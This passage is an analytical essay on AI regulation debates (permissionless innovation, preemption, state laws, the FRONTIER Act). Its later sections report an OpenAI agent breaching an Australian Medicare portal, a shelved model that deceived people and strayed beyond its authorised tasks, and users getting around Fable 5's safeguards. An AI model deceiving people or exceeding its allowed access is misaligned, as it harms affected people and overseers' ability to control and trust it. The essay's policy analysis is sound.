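Their example was the European Union's draft AI law of 2021. It would have banned a few practices, such as manipulating people subliminally in ways that could harm them. For many other systems it relied on voluntary codes of conduct and transparency, both of which Thierer recommends. The draft shows that one law can combine the two approaches, but it also had a middle tier of "high-risk" systems, which developers would have to assess against legal requirements before selling them. Mercatus objects most to that kind of rule, which the summary omits.

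Thierer had already conceded part of the point in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), the text of a talk. He said that precaution comes in many forms and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. He thought most people on his own side used "permissionless innovation" to mean something like "don't rush to regulate". He gave a better reply in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), where he accepted that many hybrids exist but argued that the law's default must still lean towards either restricting innovation or allowing it.

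He is right that a default matters, but AI doesn't need a single default for every use. A legislature can start with a green light for spam filters and a red light for surgical robots, which is roughly what the European draft attempted. Rosner and Bakir therefore have a good answer to anyone who proposes permissionless innovation as the rule for all AI. But they have not shown that any particular use should start with a red light, which has to be argued case by case.

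### Harms that victims cannot see

Lawsuits work when the victim knows something went wrong. In Etzioni's hypothetical example, one racial group in a lender's data defaults three times as often as another. Software trained on the data learns the pattern and applies it to new applicants, including those who would have repaid. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, so to win in court they would have to learn that software made the decision, find out how it treated other people, and show that race made the difference. The sum at stake may also be too small to interest a lawyer.

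The best reply is that human prejudice is harder to detect. A loan officer's decision has no code to examine, but an investigator can test a program by sending it a thousand invented applications that differ only in race. Public agencies can also bring cases that no single victim would. On this view, the move to software should make discrimination law easier to enforce, without anyone having to approve the software first.

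This reply is sound if outsiders can access the software. Latanya Sweeney could test online advertisements for bias because anyone can use a search engine, but a lender's model sits on private computers. Someone would have to require the lender to keep records and allow testing, and the Mercatus study raised doubts about such audits. A duty to keep records needn't delay a product's release, and it would make later remedies more effective. So hidden harms are a good reason for disclosure rules but a much weaker one for licensing.

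In a 2023 study, Thierer went further and accepted that precaution "may be needed" for one use, pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. ITIF, by contrast, lists a ban on government facial recognition among the policies it considers unwise, arguing that police would lose a tool against sex trafficking and passport fraud.

### Errors that nobody survives

Wildavsky's case for trial and error assumes that people survive their errors and can learn from them. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that humanity's approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Although Sunstein is hostile to strong precaution, he reached a related view about extreme harms and defended two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006).

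Sunstein's first principle concerns irreversible harm. When regulators don't know how likely or how large such a harm is, he said, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, as an investor buys an option. His second principle calls for special precautions when a catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from a truly enormous loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money today and whose benefits come decades later. And regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities at all, which is uncertainty in Knight's sense. Hagemann had used Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty to justify doing nothing. Sunstein still wanted regulators to consider the downsides of a precaution, including any new catastrophe it might cause. Applied to AI, his first principle would favour an agency that studies advanced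 systems and has the power to stop one later.

A rough calculation, which none of these authors makes, shows how much the size of the harm matters. Suppose an AI rule cost 112,400 lives through delay, the toll that Thierer and Watney projected if driverless cars spread 25 percent more slowly. Suppose the same rule slightly reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive. It would break even if

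112,400 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000014, or about 1 in 71,000.

Cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.9986 percent would be enough. If delay led to a hundred times as many deaths, the rule would have to cut the risk from 1 percent to about 0.86 percent. The calculation treats all lives as equal and leaves out future generations and the benefits of AI other than lives saved. Counting future generations would favour the rule, while counting the other benefits would weigh against it.

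But such probabilities are guesses. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 71,000 in the chance of an event that has never happened, and anyone free to assume one can justify almost any rule. The same arithmetic can favour speed. Thierer argues that blocking innovation may deprive people of technologies that would reduce other existential risks, and if AI lowered the chance of a deadly pandemic by 1 in 71,000, delaying it would be the reckless choice. The calculation therefore can't show that a rule is worth having, but it does show that a large death toll from delay isn't enough reason to reject one, at least for anyone who thinks the danger is real and the rule would reduce it.

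The rule might not reduce the danger, though. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate effectively, even compared with earlier technologies. The rule might also push research abroad. Hagemann warned in 2017 that companies would move their research to countries with lighter rules, which is easier for AI than for most technologies because researchers can rent computing power remotely. In that case the country with the rule would suffer the harm from delay, and the danger would remain. This is a strong objection to research controls that one country adopts alone. It is weaker against rules on what companies may sell, because foreign developers that want American customers have to follow those too.

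### Thierer's reply of 2023

The fullest answer from the permissionless side is Thierer's 2023 study, which responds to Bostrom directly. Thierer asks whether global controls on AI would work, and whether they might create a bigger existential risk than the one they were meant to prevent. He doesn't claim that people could learn from an extinction.

Bostrom proposed several kinds of control for dangerous technologies, including limits on access to materials and, at the extreme, worldwide surveillance. Thierer mostly addresses surveillance. He argues that good and bad uses of robotics draw on the same basic science, so inspectors would have to watch researchers everywhere, all the time. He says no government would let a foreign body do that, and a body that somehow got the power could bring about global totalitarianism. In Technology Liberation Front (2023) he went further, calling authoritarian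 control of computing a "very real existential risk" and powerful AI a hypothetical one.

The danger of such a regime is a serious reason not to build it. But Thierer is judging a proposal by its worst case, which he tells regulators not to do. Global totalitarianism through AI regulation is as hypothetical as a machine takeover. And a government could license a few large laboratories without watching every scientist on earth, so the argument doesn't apply to the more modest proposals.

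Thierer's evidence on treaties is better. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. More than 30 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, never joined the 1997 treaty against land mines. The number of nuclear weapons fell from over 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000, but Thierer says nobody can tell how much of the decline came from agreements and how much from the expense of making the weapons. He expects AI to be harder to control because code costs almost nothing to copy.

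That is true of code, but the most powerful systems also need a great deal of hardware. Thierer's own study describes the "enormous" computing power behind them, reports a British plan to spend £900 million on a research computing facility, and notes that Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips. To show that AI escapes physical controls, he cites a 2016 article on research with consumer hardware. But the March 2023 open letter he was answering asked laboratories to pause training only of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nobody was training such systems on consumer hardware.

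Thierer makes one large exception, for "killer robots". He writes that everyone would agree their risks are tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, and that some precautionary regulation may be required. In 2016 he had listed five conditions for such regulation, including "highly probable" and "immediate", which he omits here. If three are enough for weapons, someone worried about superintelligence has much less to prove. Few people doubt that losing control of such a machine would be catastrophic and irreversible, so the argument would be about whether the danger is tangible.

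For everything else, he recommends constant communication between governments and developers, voluntary standards, and committees to coordinate them. He compares this to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Talking is easy and may well prevent misunderstandings. But the Soviet weapons programme is a problem for this proposal too, since a code of conduct is unlikely to restrain a government that secretly breaks a treaty.

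## The argument in AI policy from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Congress was discussing licences for advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to do it. In 2017 Thierer and his co-authors had argued mainly against law professors. Their warning about regulatory capture became easier to believe once a leading company was asking for the kind of regulator they opposed.

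Thierer made the case for permissionless innovation from the R Street Institute, which he joined after twelve years at Mercatus. Analysts at Mercatus and at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argued for light regulation.

### From the Biden order to the fight over state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much milder than a licensing requirement. Developers of the largest models had to report their safety tests to the government, but they didn't have to wait for approval. Thierer (2024) still attacked the order as policy by executive fiat at a House hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". He wanted Congress to write a national framework that favoured innovation.

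The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, kept the 2021 draft's pre-sale checks on high-risk systems and added duties for the makers of general-purpose models. In May 2025 Thierer told another House subcommittee that American developers risked being squeezed between the "Brussels Effect" of European rules and the "Sacramento Effect" of state ones.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. They would not have needed state approval to release a model, but the state could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

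Federal policy then moved towards permissionless innovation. President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. His AI Action Plan, released that July, proposed withdrawing federal funds from states with "burdensome" AI rules, StateScoop reported. R Street and Mercatus had wanted lighter rules for years, but that doesn't show that their papers caused any of this, let alone an op-ed from 2017. AI companies wanted lighter rules too, and had far more money to spend on lobbying. The clearest link is Dean Ball, a former Mercatus fellow who worked in the White House in 2025 and helped draft the plan.

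In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, says the measure would have left laws of general application alone and replaced the rest with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Republicans looked for another way to pass it that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again.

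Meanwhile, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers don't need approval before a release, so by the standards of permissionless innovation SB 53 is far easier to accept than a licence. One of Thierer's favourite objections, that compliance costs crush small firms, hardly applies, because most of the law's duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

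The objection does apply to another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, points out that the law applies to developers of any size, so a start-up has the same duty as OpenAI.

### What Thierer now asks for

Thierer's most recent testimony to Congress, in March 2026, was about telephones and broadcasting. He told a House subcommittee that computing and online commerce had flourished because they escaped "Mother, May I" licensing, and warned against letting the communications regulator become a "Federal Computer Commission" (Thierer 2026). His fullest recent statement on AI was in September 2025, when he told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress must "act promptly" on a national framework (Thierer 2025).

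He proposed dividing AI regulation between Washington and the states. States could no longer regulate frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) or the companies that build them, nor could they require bias audits or impact assessments before a system goes into use. Only the federal government could impose such rules. States would keep their ordinary consumer protection and discrimination laws, which they could enforce after harm occurred. They would also keep control over the use of AI in their own police forces, schools and elections.

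The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body inside the Commerce Department, would oversee the safety and security of frontier models. Thierer said Congress could give it more authority and money. He also allowed for new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules if they passed a strict cost-benefit test.

This is a change from the 2017 study, which put new legal measures near the end of its checklist. Thierer now wants a statute quickly, mainly to stop other statutes, and he accepts a federal overseer for a class of systems the study barely discussed. He still rejects prior approval, but a body that oversees safety has to see what developers are doing, so he has moved closer to the "insight" that Musk asked for.

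Thierer still hasn't resolved how much after-the-fact law he can tolerate. His plan depends on state courts and attorneys general to punish harmful uses. Yet in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, he complains of trial lawyers who will bring "endless frivolous claims" based on broad theories of algorithmic harm. Some of those claims may well be frivolous, but if lawsuits are to replace audits, somebody has to bring them, and the early ones will test new theories.

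### Why preemption divides the free-market side

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is awkward for people who favor both free markets and strong state governments. They usually favor the two for related reasons. When fifty states compete, a business can leave one that regulates badly, and the others can learn from its mistake. This is why Americans call the states "laboratories."

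Threatening to leave a state is less effective for software companies, because a company that moves its offices from California to Texas must still follow California's rules unless it gives up its Californian customers. Thierer answers the laboratory argument by saying that the experiment fails when one or two large states effectively set the rule for everyone. He counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Those numbers overstate the burden, because most bills never become law. Three Democratic governors who had voiced concern about a patchwork of state laws gave him better evidence, though one of them, Kathy Hochul of New York, signed a frontier-model law of her own three months later.

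The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, looked at the same states that month and found none about to set national policy for AI as a whole. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law, and its leaders were already considering changes. Carnegie judged universal preemption probably unnecessary. But it agreed with Thierer that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, because that industry is national and federal officials are building expertise in it.

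State legislators object to losing their powers before Congress has put anything in their place. Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, called the moratorium a major step backwards. Katie Fry Hester is a Democratic state senator in Maryland, but Republicans have objected too. Of the more than 200 state legislators who asked Congress in June 2026 to drop preemption from a new bill, 98 were Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

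Wildavsky's case for trial and error also gives the states some support. If nobody knows which AI rules work, fifty legislatures will find out faster than one, and a bad state law does less damage than a bad national law. Thierer accepts this reasoning for experiments he likes. In Lawfare, a site on law and security, he and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier praised a Utah office that relaxes rules for companies in exchange for agreed safeguards. Unlike Utah's experiment, a Californian duty on how companies train models has effects outside the state, and here Thierer has the better argument. Effects on other states are a much weaker reason to preempt rules on how a local employer or landlord uses a model.

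Many free-market groups have settled on a compromise. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter, asked Congress to preempt only certain AI-specific state laws temporarily while it works out a lasting framework. Supporters of state autonomy may reasonably question how long the preemption would last.

### A shutdown, and no statute

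With Congress deadlocked, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Thierer had suggested in September that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission might investigate state AI laws that harmed competition.

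On 12 June 2026 the president's Commerce Department took a step that no state had attempted, using export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company switched the models off for everyone. Officials reportedly acted because Amazon had warned that users could get around Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. Access returned after 19 days. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) observes that the United States has no clear, public process for such a decision.

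Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, called the order worse than the licensing agency they had long opposed. (Neil Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which also signed the January letter.) A licensing agency at least publishes its requirements, whereas here a few officials had removed a product from the market without publicly explaining why. Chilson and Thierer asked Congress for a statute on frontier model safety, under civilian control, with "clear standards and transparent procedures".

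Anthropic also wanted a statute, but a stronger one. According to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), the company said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process grounded in technical facts. Chilson and Thierer suspect this would turn into licensing. They don't address the hardest question about their own statute, which is what it would let officials do about a model that really is dangerous.

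The episode supports their complaint about arbitrary power and weakens the advice to wait. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but this did not leave developers free to release them. Officials who thought they saw an emergency used the most readily available power, which was designed for exports. A statute wouldn't necessarily have stopped them, but it would have given Anthropic a standard to cite.

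Eight days earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan had released a draft of such a statute that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks and independent checks for advanced models. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

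By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the progress of attempts to override state AI laws without one. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict, and the privacy group EPIC replies that the commission has no such authority. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado law, but the state replaced it with a milder one in May, before any court ruled.

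The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would let stricter state laws stand. This would defeat Thierer's purpose, because California could keep setting the highest standard.

Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts investigations, no comprehensive federal law, and more state rules. Londono is more hopeful in Cato's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). He argues that the two sides might agree on light regulation because any bill must survive a presidential veto.

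A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), by Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, says policymakers now openly discuss many such ideas, though it admits they are tempting to dismiss as too radical.

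### The forecast of narrow AI

The 2017 study predicted that most AI would stay weak and specialised for decades. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows that this forecast was badly wrong, because it can both design proteins and break into computer networks, which no narrow system could do. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on the model's designs bound to their targets, though specialised models had helped. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the same model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access.

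Anthropic's Claude is just as general. It writes most of Anthropic's code, and in November it found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Developers also run such models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The study's advice to sort technologies by risk is hard to follow when the same model can design a protein and break into a network. Officials can still regulate each use, but somebody also has to evaluate the model itself. Thierer concedes this in his 2025 testimony when he treats frontier models as a separate category. This does not show that a licensing agency would judge such models well. Evaluating something this general is harder than the job the study predicted officials would do badly.

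### Lawsuits after the harm

Character.AI, which let users talk to invented companions, comes closest to a test of ex post remedies. A Florida mother sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and other families followed. A year later the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several cases. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported its bankruptcy in October 2026. A buyer has since bid a little over $32 million for the platform, about 3 percent of its former value, and plans to keep it running.

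The lawsuits very probably helped to change how the company treated children, and no regulator had to approve a chatbot first. This is roughly what Thierer says courts can do. But the change came after children had died, and anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company has to wait with its other creditors. Scherer's 2016 proposal included a fund for such claims. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy, since companies fail for many reasons. It also isn't clear that a test before release would have prevented the deaths, because an examiner would have had to imagine a lonely teenager talking to the product for months. A rule against offering companion chatbots to children would have been simpler and wouldn't have required anyone to get a licence.

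The Medicare case shows a different weakness. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but the incident was "completely unacceptable". For about three months, Australia could not have sued, fined or questioned anyone over the breach, because it didn't know the breach had happened.

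A duty to report incidents quickly would address this without delaying any product, and Thierer's current position allows for one. But California's SB 53 covers loss of control over a model mainly where it causes death or injury, so a breach that hurt nobody might not have to be reported. The harm here was small, and one case can't show how often companies stay silent. OpenAI does disclose some cases voluntarily, and had published 19 of agents misbehaving by mid-October, but the government with an interest in this case needed to know about it in June.

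### A company that held back

OpenAI also supplied the best recent example of self-regulation. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to shelve it, and Musk had told the governors in 2017 that a company that held back alone would lose to its rivals.

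OpenAI didn't hold back for long. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it gave up perhaps a month or two of sales, while Musk's argument is about much longer pauses. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders know about the model it withheld, but they can't tell whether the models it released deserved to pass.

Some insiders have doubts. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Two resignations are thin evidence about companies with thousands of employees, especially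 since people who leave in protest aren't a random sample. But Robinson worked on documents the public has to rely on, so his complaint deserves more weight than most. His complaint is also a good argument for the whistleblower protections in SB 53, which don't restrict research.

### What delay would cost

In 2017 defenders of permissionless innovation had to rely on forecasts of the benefits that would be lost to delay, but they now have measurements, and one of the best comes from medical diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more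 typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

If even a modest part of that gap holds in real clinics, a year's delay would harm many patients. The gap is better evidence for Wildavsky's point about delay than Thierer and Watney had for driverless cars. But the study used simulated cases, measured correct diagnoses rather than recoveries, and didn't test what happens when a tired doctor has to decide whether to believe the machine. Settling these questions would take trials with patients, which a medical regulator would also ask for.

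The result is less relevant to the laws in dispute since 2023. SB 53 and the Biden order required disclosure, which would have delayed a diagnostic tool only briefly, if at all. A general pause on advanced models could have delayed it longer, because Microsoft built an earlier version of the system on other companies' general-purpose models. A rule that blocks such a model because of its hacking skills also blocks the diagnostic tools that depend on it.
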